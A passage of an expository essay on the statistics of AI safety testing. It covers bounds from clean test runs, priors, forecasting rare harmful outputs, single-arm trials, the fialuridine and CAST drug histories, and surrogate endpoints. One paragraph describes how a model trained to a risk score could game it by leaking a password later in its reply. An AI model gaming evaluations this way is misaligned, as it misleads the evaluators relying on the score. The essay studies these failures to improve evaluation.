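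Kaur then compares a clean result with a single observed failure. For the last pair of rates above, one harmful answer in 520 has a likelihood ratio of 1.54, which moves the odds further toward danger than a clean result would move them toward safety. With 520 prompts, the two results are equally strong evidence when the higher rate is about 1 in 750, and the clean result is stronger evidence when that rate is above 1 in 750. Doubling the number of prompts halves the rate at which the two results are equally strong.

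This is correct, but Kaur's main example could mislead. She says that at a harm rate of 1 per cent, a clean result on 520 prompts carries 1.4 times the evidence of a single observed harm. At that rate, the single harm is also evidence for the safer model, as Kaur notes later. We would expect about five harmful answers at a rate of 1 in 100 and two or three at 1 in 200, so seeing only one favours the lower rate. With 520 prompts, a single harm is evidence for the more dangerous model, but weaker than the evidence a clean result gives for the safer one, only at harm rates between about 1 in 750 and 1 in 375.

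If testers get a model to produce a dangerous output and can do it again, they have good evidence that the model is capable of producing it, but even hundreds of refusals don't show that it is incapable.

The most practical part of her paper is a table of the number of independent clean trials that each claim requires:

| What the clean test achieves | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
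|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less than a 5% chance of missing a harm this common | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Odds move 2-fold toward half this rate | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Odds move 10-fold toward half this rate | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Odds move 100-fold toward half this rate | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The paper is a single-author preprint from July 2026, but these figures follow directly from the formulas and are right. Its commentary on them is a little generous. It claims that current public benchmarks, the largest of which has 2,100 items, support every claim in the 1-in-100 column. The largest does, but AdvBench, with 520 prompts, and HarmBench, with 400, fall short of the 915 needed. A hundredfold shift toward 1 in 200 also won't reassure anyone who thinks 1 in 200 is far too many.

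The row a tester needs depends on how bad a mistake would be. In Kaur's example, a regulator starts from even odds that a model is safe and thinks that releasing an unsafe model is a hundred times worse than delaying a safe one. That regulator needs the bottom row, which requires more than 92,000 clean trials for a harm that occurs once in 10,000 uses.

Testers can strengthen a small test with a skilled attack instead of more prompts. Suppose the attack would succeed against 90 per cent of unsafe models and 10 per cent of safe ones. One full attempt that fails then provides about as much evidence of safety as 4,400 clean prompts in the 1-in-1,000 comparison. If the attack would also succeed against 85 per cent of safe models, a failed attempt is only weak evidence of safety. To find out how much a failure shows, testers have to try the attack on a model they know to be unsafe, and Kaur reports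 that laboratories almost never publish that result. They must also count the whole attempt as one trial, even if it involved a hundred messages, because each message built on the reply to the one before.

### What the tester believed beforehand

Kaur's regulator started from even odds, and the starting point matters a great deal when the test is small. Suppose a chatbot's true rate of harm is either 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. A clean run of 98 sessions has a probability of 37 per cent in the first case and 91 per cent in the second. Bayes' rule multiplies each of these by the prior, which is the probability that someone gave to each rate before the test:

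| Belief in the 1-in-100 rate before the test | After 98 clean sessions |
|---|---|
| 10% | 4% |
| 50% | 29% |
| 90% | 79% |

When a test finds no harm, an optimist and a sceptic can both reason correctly from the result and still disagree about whether the chatbot is probably dangerous, because they started with different expectations.

Several priors could be called neutral, and they give different estimates. A prior that treats every rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely gives an expected rate of 1 per cent after 98 clean sessions. Another standard choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives about half that. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* cites such conflicts as a reason to base the prior on what is already known. It also argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative" and that an upper bound reported out of caution can backfire when someone uses it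 in a later decision.

A simple version of the rule of three includes prior knowledge. Browne, in the published *Comments and Replies* on that paper, cites it as 3/(n + b), where b works roughly like a number of earlier clean sessions. If experience with similar chatbots justified setting b at 999, the bound would be 0.30 per cent before the test and 0.27 per cent after 98 clean sessions, so nearly all of the reassurance would come from the earlier experience. That is legitimate if the other chatbots really are similar, but a developer who wants a low bound has a motive to think they are. Showing the result under a sceptical prior as well would let readers see how the choice of prior affects the bound.

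### Extrapolating from near misses

All these calculations treat each session as a pass or a fail. A test can give more information if it also records how close the system came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) used this idea to estimate risks in deployments far larger than its tests.

A language model's output is partly random, so a question it refuses once may get a harmful answer on the five-hundredth try. Jones and colleagues call the chance that a given question produces the harmful behaviour its elicitation probability. They measure this probability for every question in the test and convert it to a score by taking the negative logarithm of its negative logarithm. The highest score tends to rise by about the same amount with each tenfold increase in the number of questions, so they fit a straight line to the ten highest scores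 and extend it.

For example, suppose the worst question in 100 has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, and the worst in 1,000 has one of 1 in 1,000. This tenfold increase in the number of questions shrinks the logarithm of the probability by a quarter. If the line holds, each further tenfold increase does the same. The tester can then forecast, possibly without having seen a harmful answer, a probability of about 1 in 180 for the worst question in 10,000 and about 1 in 50 for the worst in 100,000.

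The rule of three still holds, because the method replaces missing data with an assumption about the shape of the tail, which is the distribution of the few riskiest questions.

The forecasts were fairly accurate under the conditions Jones and colleagues tested. They generated questions designed to extract instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, then used 100 to 1,000 of them to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. With 900 questions and a deployment of 90,000, 86 per cent of the forecasts fell within a factor of ten of the actual risk, compared with 72 per cent across all settings. The method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, while a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores did so 72 per cent of the time.

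Some forecasts were far off, however. The average error across settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72 per cent, the other 28 per cent must have been off by a factor of several thousand on average. Most of these tests measured the chance that a model would produce one particular sentence, because that is easy to compute. A smaller experiment counted any answer containing a key word, which is closer to what matters, and its errors were much smaller. The researchers drew the test questions and the "deployment" questions from the same source, and they acknowledge that they didn't study what happens when real users ask different things.

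### What later work found

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sought to reduce the computation needed to measure elicitation probabilities. They first showed why one answer per question is not enough. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6 per cent of 313 harmful questions when it answered each one once. When it answered each question 10,000 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 per cent of them.

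Running 10,000 tries for every question is impractical, so the researchers used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activity to make a version that misbehaves readily, sampled from that version, and weighted each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to give it compared with the altered one. If the altered model is a thousand times as likely to give an answer, that answer counts for a thousandth. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, whereas the rule of three could give an upper bound no lower than 6 in 1,000. The technique requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers usually lack, and it relies on another model to judge what is harmful.

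It may also have limits for the rarest outputs. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, warn that existing estimators are fragile for such outputs, and that some return zero for events that do happen.

Angell and colleagues also found that innocent rewording can greatly change the risk. For one question about demeaning people because of their gender, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B rose from about 1 in 7 million to 1 in 700 when they chose the worst of 25 paraphrases. They still forecast the worst case among unseen questions quite accurately. But they split the paraphrases at random into a test set and a deployment set, so most questions probably had versions in both, which made the forecast easier than one for questions written by strangers.

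Jones and colleagues' method did badly in a harder trial. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied it to real users' prompts labeled toxic in a public collection of chatbot conversations. They forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they picked to show a large error, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

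The researchers give two main reasons why extrapolation can fail. The tail may curve upward instead of following a straight line, or the test set may lack a rare kind of prompt that is much more dangerous than the rest. They tested the second problem with a set of prompts in which 0.32 per cent were specially optimised attacks. By the formula for a clean test, a sample of 44 prompts has an 87 per cent chance of containing none of these attacks, while a deployment of 891 prompts has a 94 per cent chance of containing at least one. If the sample contains none, the line describes only the ordinary prompts. No method of extrapolation can correct for this if a model's behaviour on common prompts reveals little about its behaviour on the rare kind.

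Schwarzer and Niekum change the model. They trained it so that its riskiest responses fall closer to the line, which cut the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60 in a game where users try to extract a password. But the model could learn to improve its score without becoming safer, for instance by revealing the password later in its reply, in a part the score doesn't cover. To check for this, they also sampled 8,064 full replies from a larger version of the model. It leaked the password in 388 of them before training and in none afterwards, which puts the rate after training below about 1 in 2,700 if the replies were independent.

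## What can be learned about harm without a comparison group?

A single-arm test gives the total number of bad events among its participants. To learn how many the system caused, testers must subtract the number that would have happened anyway, which they usually estimate from a comparison group.

Suppose 100 patients use a chatbot before seeing a doctor, and five of them go to an emergency room within a month. If 3 per cent of the clinic's patients normally do so, about 18 per cent of such tests would have five or more visits even if the chatbot were harmless, compared with about 72 per cent if it doubled the risk. Five visits would therefore be a mild warning. If the normal figure were 8 per cent, the same five visits would look reassuring, so nobody can interpret the count without knowing the normal figure.

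### Other explanations for the result

The people who join a test may be less likely to come to harm than the people who will use the product. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested a Google chatbot that helps patients prepare for a doctor's appointment. Their participants were Android users who already had Google's health app and had opted into research, so the researchers suspect they were more health literate than most patients. If such people come to no harm, it may be partly because they recognise bad advice.

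The European Medicines Agency's *Reflection paper on establishing efficacy based on single-arm trials* (2024) explains that the selection of participants distorts results more in a single-arm test than in a randomised one. In a randomised trial, careful volunteers end up in both groups, so they distort the comparison only if the treatment affects them differently from other people. They shift the result of a single-arm test even if the treatment has no effect.

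The second problem is that some users would come to harm even without the AI system. Suppose 100,000 people use a companion chatbot for a month and some of them attempt suicide. A few people in any group that large would do so, and lonely people who seek out a chatbot are probably at higher risk than average, so we can't tell from the count alone whether the chatbot contributed. Cancer researchers have the same difficulty with side effects. According to Lu, Wang and Lu (2024), in *Considerations for Single-Arm Trials to Support Accelerated Approval of Oncology Drugs*, the symptoms of the disease often look just like the side effects of the drug, so nobody can estimate the true rate of drug-induced harm without a control group.

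Outcomes can also change over time for reasons unrelated to the AI system. Someone who downloads an anxiety chatbot after a terrible week will probably feel better two weeks later, whatever the chatbot wrote, because ordinary weeks usually follow terrible ones. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. Outside conditions can change too. A hospital that starts using an AI triage tool in January may have fewer admissions by April because the flu season has ended.

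Finally, people tend to report what they expect. Office workers who hear that an AI assistant saves time will probably say that it saved them time. Expectations can also make a system look worse, since users who read a warning about bad advice may report worries they would otherwise have forgotten. Graders have expectations too, and one who knows that an answer came from a chatbot may look harder for mistakes. To limit this in drug trials, the European Medicines Agency recommends objective measurements and assessors who don't know whether a result is from before or after treatment. Hiding the timing would be easy with a scan, but harder with a live conversation that a supervisor has to watch.

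### Fialuridine

In 1993, physicians at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) gave an experimental drug called fialuridine to 15 outpatients with chronic hepatitis B, a viral infection that slowly damages the liver. They randomly assigned each patient to one of two doses. Every patient received the drug, so this was in effect a single-arm trial for judging its harms. The details come mostly from the official inquiry, the Institute of Medicine's *Review of the Fialuridine (FIAU) Clinical Trials* (1995).

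By the third month, the drug seemed to be working very well. The amount of virus had fallen in all ten patients who had started in March and April, and it had become undetectable in six. Side effects were getting worse, but on 22 June the investigators met a representative of the manufacturer, Eli Lilly, and decided to continue for another week because the benefit was so marked.

Three days later, a man who had stopped taking the drug 17 days earlier went to hospital with a failing liver. The investigators halted the trial the next day, but the damage continued. Seven of the ten patients who had taken fialuridine for more than two months developed severe toxicity. Five died, and the other two survived after liver transplants. In *Response to the FDA Task Force Report on Fialuridine*, written for the consumer group Public Citizen, Wolfe and Reid (1993) counted eight patients with serious damage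 to the liver or pancreas.

When the trial began, the investigators already knew of eight deaths among people who had taken fialuridine or a parent drug that the body converts into it. Three had died of liver failure and one of an inflamed pancreas, both of which later turned out to be typical of fialuridine poisoning. But the investigators had a plausible alternative explanation for each death, because many of these earlier patients had AIDS, some took other toxic medicines, and hepatitis B can destroy the liver by itself.

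Even with hindsight, the inquiry agreed with the investigators about most of these deaths. The exception was a 59-year-old man known as patient 4D, who died in January 1993, four months after finishing a 28-day course of fialuridine and two months after gallbladder surgery. The Institute of Medicine later called his the first unequivocal death from the drug. The investigators had suspected the drug and told new patients in person that it might have killed him, but the written consent form did not list death as a risk.

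A comparison group of similar size probably would not have shown in time whether the treatment was toxic. The inquiry assumed that between 2 and 4 per cent of such hepatitis patients die each year. At those rates, 24 untreated patients, the number in patient 4D's trial, would have a 21 to 38 per cent chance of at least one death in six months, so one death among the treated patients was not an unusual number. When the inquiry compared expected with actual deaths across the trials, it found convincing statistical evidence of toxicity only in the last trial, where all the deaths came after the investigators had stopped it.

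The unusual pattern of patient 4D's illness was better evidence. He had a dangerous build-up of lactic acid, an inflamed pancreas and fat in his liver cells, a combination that hepatitis B doesn't normally cause. When the same pattern appeared in the 1993 trial, the investigators immediately suspected the drug. A single unusual case can be more informative than a count if the underlying disease rarely causes anything like it.

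The usual warning sign, a rise in liver enzymes, was ambiguous too. Doctors generally take it as evidence of liver damage, but enzymes also rise when a hepatitis B treatment works, because the immune system is destroying infected cells. In the previous trial, eight of the nine patients who cleared the virus had such a rise, and the investigators took it as a sign of success. They wrote no rule for reducing the dose when enzymes rose, because they didn't want to stop a treatment that was working. The inquiry agreed with their interpretation of those eight cases. The fatal cases typically involved only small rises, so a rule based on enzymes might not have helped.

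An FDA task force proposed that researchers analyse early trials as if the drug had caused every adverse event. The Institute of Medicine strongly disagreed, because this would ignore other evidence about the cause and lead companies to abandon good drugs. I expect most chatbot developers to side with the institute, but its approach is weak when participants are already ill, because some other cause is nearly always plausible.

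The inquiry supported comparison groups in early trials, mainly because they keep researchers alert to the difference between the effects of the drug and those of the disease. But it did not expect them to reveal many harms, and wrote that most harmful effects of a treatment will go undetected in a typical early trial of 20 to 40 patients with short follow-up.

### When regulators accept a single group

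Regulators accept single-arm trials as the main evidence for some drugs. The European Medicines Agency asks whether the trial can "isolate" the effect of the treatment, meaning that patients have outcomes that could not have occurred without it. For example, chronic hepatitis C seldom clears up by itself, so a cure after treatment is good evidence that the treatment worked. Survival time is usually unsuitable because patients live for varying periods with or without the drug. Symptoms are also usually unsuitable if the disease comes and goes. The agency says a trial will meet the condition perfectly only in exceptional cases.

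If the outcome sometimes occurs without treatment, the agency wants the company to set a threshold for success before the trial and justify it from what is known about the disease. The whole confidence interval should lie on the favorable side of the threshold. The agency also objects strongly when a company plans a trial as exploratory, sees the data, and presents the trial as the main evidence. An AI developer who cites a feasibility study as proof of safety is doing something similar.

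The paper is mainly about benefits, and it describes establishing safety through single-arm trials as "fraught with substantial shortcomings". One reason is that harms are harder to isolate. Large tumours rarely shrink on their own, but people with cancer often get infections, feel exhausted and die. A single-arm trial can therefore show that a cancer drug does something much more easily than it can show that the drug does no harm. Single-arm tests of chatbots are usually about harm, and they have the same problem, because missed diagnoses and suicide attempts also happen to people who have never used a chatbot. The exception is harm that consists of the model's own output, such as a leaked password, because the rate without the model is zero.

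Cancer drugs provide the longest record of what happens after such approvals. Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Use of Single-Arm Trials for US Food and Drug Administration Drug Approval*, counted 176 uses of cancer drugs that the FDA approved on single-arm trials from 2002 to 2021. Of these, 116 were accelerated approvals, in which the FDA lets a drug onto the market early and requires the company to confirm the benefit later. By the end of 2021, companies had confirmed the benefit for 45 (38 per cent), 61 (52 per cent) were still waiting for confirmation, and 10 (9 per cent) had been withdrawn.

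Of the 55 cases with an outcome, about four in five were confirmed, but the 61 unresolved cases may turn out worse because failures can take years to emerge. According to *Comparison of the conditional approvals for anticancer drugs supported by single-arm trials*, companies had withdrawn 31 accelerated cancer approvals in the United States by the end of August 2025, and 23 of these rested on single-arm trials. This doesn't by itself show that single-arm approvals fail more often, because that depends on what share of all accelerated cancer approvals relied on such trials. The 23 withdrawn single-arm approvals had lasted five years on average. Of 67 drugs still awaiting confirmation, 18 had passed their deadline.

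Even tumour shrinkage is not always reliable evidence that a drug works. The FDA approved nivolumab for a form of liver cancer after a single-arm trial in which tumours responded in 14.3 per cent of patients. A speaker quoted in The Hospitalist pointed out that this was lower than the 20 per cent response to a placebo in a trial of a different tumour. The manufacturer withdrew that use of the drug in 2021.

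Lu and colleagues list two conditions they consider necessary for a single-arm approval: a serious disease with no effective treatment, and a cancer so rare that it would be hard to recruit patients for a randomised trial. Neither condition applies to a general medical chatbot, because it has many potential users and ordinary care is an obvious alternative. The FDA now prefers randomised trials even for accelerated approval, but a study described in *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* (Al-Faruque, 2026) found that approvals based on single-arm trials are becoming more common.

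### An AI system that passed a single-arm trial

IDx-DR is software that examines photographs of the retina for damage caused by diabetes and decides whether the patient should see an eye specialist. The FDA authorised it in 2018 after a trial by Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues in ten primary care practices. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes, gave them all the same test, and could analyse 819 of them. They had set targets in advance of 85 per cent for sensitivity, the share of diseased patients the software detects, and 82.5 per cent for specificity, the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. Sensitivity was 87.2 per cent and specificity was 90.7 per cent.

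This trial could measure the software's accuracy without a comparison group, because accuracy depended on whether each eye had the disease on the day of the test, not on what would have happened to the patient without the software. Specialists at a separate reading centre graded more detailed images of the same eyes, so the researchers could check each of the software's answers against those grades.

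The targets were useful because the software could have missed them. Its estimated sensitivity beat the 85 per cent target, but the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval (81.8 to 91.2 per cent) did not, so the software would have missed a stricter target of the kind the European Medicines Agency describes. The trial also did not show whether screening with IDx-DR saves anyone's sight. That depends on whether patients go to the specialist and get treatment, and on how many would have had their eyes checked anyway.

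Researchers can test a chatbot's diagnoses in much the same way if the correct answer comes from someone who hasn't seen its suggestions, but they can't test its effect on what patients do afterwards this way.

### Borrowing a comparison group

Testers without a comparison group can use an external control, which is data from outside the test. Developers of driverless cars, for example, compare their cars' crash rates with those of human drivers. After the fialuridine trials, the Institute of Medicine recommended research into a database of patients from past trials, which would let researchers match new patients with similar earlier ones.

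The main danger is that the two groups differ in some way that affects the outcome. Suppose that 1 per cent of a clinic's patients under 50 and 5 per cent of its older patients go to hospital each month, and that a chatbot changes neither figure. If 80 per cent of the chatbot's users are under 50, 1.8 per cent of them will go to hospital. If only 40 per cent of the patients in the clinic's old records are under 50, the figure for them will be 3.4 per cent. The chatbot would appear to have nearly halved hospital visits, when the difference is due entirely to age.

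Analysts can correct for age because clinics record it. They can correct for several characteristics at once by estimating how likely each person was to be in the test, known as a propensity score, and comparing people with similar scores. But no clinic records how readily a patient seeks a second opinion or notices a mistake. Randomisation balances such traits on average, whether or not anyone has thought of them.

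Yao and colleagues mention differences in treatment and data collection as well as in patients. Staff running a test may record minor harms that would go unrecorded in ordinary practice, which makes the AI look worse. Counting harm from different starting points can also make the AI look better. If testers count from the end of a session for chatbot users but from the booking of an appointment for past patients, anyone who fell seriously ill between booking and chatting is left out of the chatbot group but counted among the past patients.

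External controls are most convincing when the difference is too large for such biases to explain. In a stomach cancer trial that Yao and colleagues describe, the benchmark from past data was a response rate of 10 per cent, and the researchers expected the new drug to reach 25 per cent. Of the 44 patients, 19 responded, or 43 per cent, and the lower end of the confidence interval was 28 per cent. People who claim that an AI system causes no extra harm can't point to a gap like that, because they hope to find no difference, and a modest bias in the records can hide a modest harm.

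### What a comparison group adds, and what it leaves open

Many safety tests of language models check whether a model will produce dangerous information. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, argue that testers should also measure how much the model adds to what a person could do with a search engine. They complain that reports on red-teaming rarely include results from people working without the model. They propose dividing the performance of people with AI by that of people without it, so that a ratio of 1 means the AI made no difference.

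Hong, Kleinman and colleagues made such a comparison in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to do a set of biology tasks with either language models and the internet or the internet alone. Of those with language models, 5.2 per cent (about four people) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent (about five people) of those without. The difference was not statistically significant.

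Without a comparison group, the test could have been misleading. Four novices completed difficult laboratory work with a language model's help, which would sound alarming to anyone who didn't know that five had completed it without one. But the numbers are too small to show that the models made no difference. By a standard approximation, the true ratio of the success rate with language models to the rate without them could be anywhere from about 0.2 to 2.8. The group with language models also did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks.

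Vaccaro and colleagues suggest testing such a result against an effect size chosen in advance, such as a fivefold increase. The laboratory trial seems to rule out a fivefold increase for the novices and models it tested, but not a doubling. The models date from mid-2025, and newer ones may help more.

They also suggest that if nobody succeeds without AI and someone succeeds with it, making the ratio infinite, this is a sign that the model has given people a new ability. This suggestion needs care in small trials, because at the 6.6 per cent success rate seen in the laboratory trial, a comparison group of 20 people would include no successes about a quarter of the time.

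The study by Tan and colleagues shows a different limit. They randomly assigned people to either a basic chatbot or one on the same model with a structured method for preparing a patient for a visit. They analysed 866 conversations with 802 adults. Three clinicians who did not know the study's design rated a sample of 272 completed conversations, and patients filled in surveys.

| Measure | Basic chatbot | Structured chatbot |
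|---|---|---|
| Patient felt prepared for the visit | 57.0% | 73.8% |
| Patient was confident about what to ask | 67.1% | 81.4% |
| Clinician rated every step comprehensive | 50.6% | 67.2% |
| Clinician rated every step medically safe | 96.4% | 93.7% |

The comparison supports the claim that the structured method left patients feeling better prepared. It can't show whether either chatbot is better than none, because everyone used one. The structured chatbot's safety ratings were slightly lower, but the difference was not statistically significant. By a standard calculation from these figures, its share of safe conversations could still be up to 8 percentage points lower. The researchers conclude that such chatbots can "safely" help patients prepare, but they did not report a test that would rule out a difference of that size.

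Randomisation also protects a comparison only while the groups stay intact. Tan and colleagues randomised 5,960 people, but most never started a chat, and the researchers then excluded many conversations as empty, unrelated to health or outside the intended route into the study. They kept 46 per cent of the conversations with the structured chatbot and 37 per cent of those with the basic one. Of the conversations kept, 35 per cent of those with the structured chatbot concerned a specialist appointment, compared with 23 per cent of those with the basic one. Such differences may explain some of the gap in the ratings, although the main survey results on preparedness held up when the researchers adjusted for visit type.

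The researchers still relied on ratings and surveys, and did not measure whether patients' health got better or worse. Patients' answers did not correlate significantly with clinicians' ratings of the same conversations, so a patient who felt well prepared had not necessarily received better help. Two weeks later, the researchers asked patients whether the appointment had matched their expectations and whether they had raised the topics they had prepared. Only 59 respondents had seen a clinician by then, 13 of them from the basic chatbot's group.

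Following patients for longer would help, but trials of rare harms have to be large even with a comparison group. In the clinic where 3 per cent of patients normally go to an emergency room within a month, a trial would need about 750 patients in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that a chatbot had doubled that rate.

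## When does an intermediate indicator predict harm?

Testers who count an indicator instead of a rare harm assume that the indicator predicts the harm. Heart specialists made the same assumption for years, until a trial in the late 1980s showed that it had probably led to deaths. Around the same time, statisticians began to work out what conditions an indicator must meet before it can be used in place of a measure of harm.

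### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

Many heart attack survivors later have extra heartbeats that start too early in the heart's lower chambers. *Surrogate End Points in Clinical Trials* (Fleming and DeMets, 1996) reports that these people are almost four times as likely to die of heart problems as other survivors. Doctors reasoned that the extra beats could set off a fatal rhythm, and that suppressing them with a drug should therefore save lives.

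Two drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the extra beats very effectively. The FDA had approved them for patients with dangerous or troublesome rhythms, but doctors also prescribed them widely for extra beats that seemed harmless. *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (Maloney, 1989) describes a vigorous marketing campaign, with advertisements that played down the drugs' ability to cause dangerous rhythms. By the manufacturers' estimate, more than 200,000 Americans were taking one of them in April 1989. No trial had yet shown whether the drugs helped anyone live longer.

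The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute sponsored the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) to find out. Researchers recruited heart attack survivors who had at least six extra beats an hour but few or no symptoms. Doctors first tried 2,309 of them on encainide, flecainide or moricizine. According to the trial's *Preliminary report* (1989), one of the drugs suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 patients, or 75 per cent. Only those patients entered the main trial, where researchers randomly assigned them to active drug or placebo. Veeva's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST)*, a copy of the registry entry, lists 1,455 patients in the comparison of encainide and flecainide with placebo, and 272 in that of moricizine with placebo.

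The table shows the results for encainide and flecainide after an average of ten months. The final patient numbers come from Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991).

| | Encainide or flecainide | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Early count: patients | 730 | 725 |
| Deaths from arrhythmia, or cardiac arrests | 33 (4.5%) | 9 (1.2%) |
| All deaths | 56 (7.7%) | 22 (3.0%) |
| Final count: patients | 755 | 743 |
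| Sudden deaths | 43 (5.7%) | 16 (2.2%) |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The trial's safety board saw the early figures in April 1989, and the researchers stopped both drugs that month. They continued with moricizine until August 1991. In the first two weeks of treatment, 17 of 665 patients on moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who weren't taking it.

The opening phase of CAST was in effect a single-arm test with an intermediate indicator. Every patient in the main trial had passed that test, yet the drugs multiplied their death rate by about two and a half. Fainting, heart failure and nonfatal heart attacks would not have revealed the danger either, because they were about equally common in both groups.

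### Prentice's condition

Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, proposed a strict definition in the year that CAST stopped its first two drugs. An indicator should count as a surrogate only if a test of whether the treatment affects the indicator is also a valid test of whether it affects the final outcome. Buyse, Molenberghs and colleagues (2000), in *The validation of surrogate endpoints in meta-analyses of randomized experiments*, write his main condition as

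f(T|S,Z) = f(T|S)

- T is the final outcome, such as whether a patient dies within a year.
- S is the surrogate, such as the number of extra heartbeats.
- Z is the treatment, here drug or placebo.
- f is a probability distribution, which gives the chance of each possible outcome, and the vertical bar means "given".

Suppose a doctor uses a patient's heartbeat count to estimate the chance of death. If the condition holds, learning which pill the patient took would not change the estimate, because the heartbeat count already reflects the pill's entire effect on the risk. Prentice also requires that the indicator help predict the outcome, or f(T|S) ≠ f(T). Otherwise, a treatment that changed only the indicator could look effective.

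The drugs in CAST did not meet the condition. People with fewer extra heartbeats were at lower risk of death, so if the drugs had affected survival only by reducing those beats, treated patients should have died less often than the others, but they did not.

Prentice's example of breast cancer screening shows how hard the condition is to meet. Researchers hoped to compare screening programmes by counting advanced cancers, which would be quicker than counting deaths. For this to work, "advanced" must be broad enough that women outside the category have almost no risk of dying from breast cancer. It must also be narrow enough that women inside the category have the same risk whether or not they went for screening. Widening the category makes the first requirement easier to meet but the second harder.

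Criteria for a safety stop involve the same trade-off. If supervisors stop only clearly dangerous sessions, some of the sessions they let continue will lead to harm, perhaps more often with one chatbot than with another. If they stop every doubtful session, most stops will be for trivial problems, and the share that are for serious ones may differ between chatbots.

The condition also depends on which treatments researchers are comparing. Prentice suggests that blood pressure might be a surrogate for heart disease when comparing blood pressure drugs, but probably not when comparing cholesterol drugs. By the same logic, stops that track the typical mistakes of one model may not track those of its successor. Similarly, a surrogate that fails in one group of patients may not fail in another. *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, criticizes doctors for applying the CAST result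 to people with quite different heart conditions without direct evidence.

The condition is hard to check with data from one trial. In practice, researchers need a treatment that clearly changed the final outcome, and once they have shown that, they no longer need the indicator to judge that treatment. They then adjust for the indicator and see whether the treatment still predicts the outcome. If it doesn't, the indicator may be good, or the trial may be too small to detect the remaining effect.

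Buyse and colleagues ran into these problems with data on 1,194 patients with advanced ovarian cancer. The time until a patient's cancer progressed was closely related to how long she lived, with a correlation of 0.94. But the treatment's effect on survival fell just short of statistical significance, so a strict check would have stopped at that point. They also calculated the proportion of the treatment's effect on survival that passed through the indicator and got 146 per cent, which makes little sense for a proportion.

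Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about finding surrogates that meet his condition. He pointed to a large American trial in which treatment lowered blood pressure, smoking and cholesterol without the expected fall in deaths from heart disease. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a guideline for trial reports, still calls his criteria conceptually important but of little practical use.

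### Why correlation between people is not enough

People with a high fever are more likely to die of an infection than people with a mild one, so a doctor can use fever to judge who is in danger. But the doctor can't infer from this that a treatment that lowers the fever, such as a cold bath, will also reduce the danger. Fleming and DeMets make the general point that a measure can correlate with an outcome without being a valid surrogate for it.

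Buyse and colleagues therefore separate two kinds of association. The individual-level association describes whether people with a worse indicator have worse outcomes, after allowing for treatment. The trial-level association describes whether treatments that improve the indicator more also improve the outcome more. To estimate the latter, they collect several randomised trials that measured both. For patients in trial i, they fit two equations:

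S = aᵢ + αᵢZ + error

T = bᵢ + βᵢZ + error

Z is 1 for treated patients and 0 for the others, so aᵢ and bᵢ are the averages in the comparison group. The treatment's effect on the indicator is αᵢ, and its effect on the final outcome is βᵢ. Researchers can plot each trial's pair of effects as a point on a graph. If the points lie close to a sloping line, they can use a new treatment's effect on the indicator to predict its effect on the outcome.

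The usual summary is R²(trial), which in its simplest form is the squared correlation between treatments' effects on the indicator and their effects on the outcome. It ranges from 0, where the effect on the indicator does not help predict the effect on the outcome, to 1, where it predicts it perfectly. In trials of treatments that merely cool the patient, fever would have a low R²(trial), even though it predicts well which patients will die.

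*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) adapts the method to language models and proves that an indicator can meet Prentice's condition within every trial and still have no trial-level association. This can happen if the link between indicator and outcome changes from one setting to another. The paper also shows that the reverse is possible.

The method needs a lot of data. *Validation of Minimal Residual Disease as Surrogate Endpoint for Event-Free Survival*, a study of childhood leukaemia, gives ten trials as the minimum for the trial level. The researchers had only two, so they grouped the hospitals by region and treated the 28 groups as separate trials. Buyse and colleagues similarly split their four ovarian cancer trials into 50 units. Splitting trials adds points to the graph but no new treatments, so it provides little evidence about how the indicator would behave with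 a new kind of drug.

### How much must the indicator improve?

An R² of 0.6 is hard to turn into a decision. Burzykowski and Buyse (2006), in *Surrogate threshold effect*, proposed a more practical measure, which is the smallest effect on the surrogate that would let researchers predict a nonzero effect on the final outcome.

On the graph of past trials, a band around the line shows where the result of a new trial would probably fall. For a small improvement in the indicator, the band includes zero, so the treatment may do nothing for the outcome. The surrogate threshold effect is the smallest improvement in the indicator for which the whole band lies on the side of benefit. A weak relationship between indicator and outcome, or too few trials, widens the band and raises the threshold.

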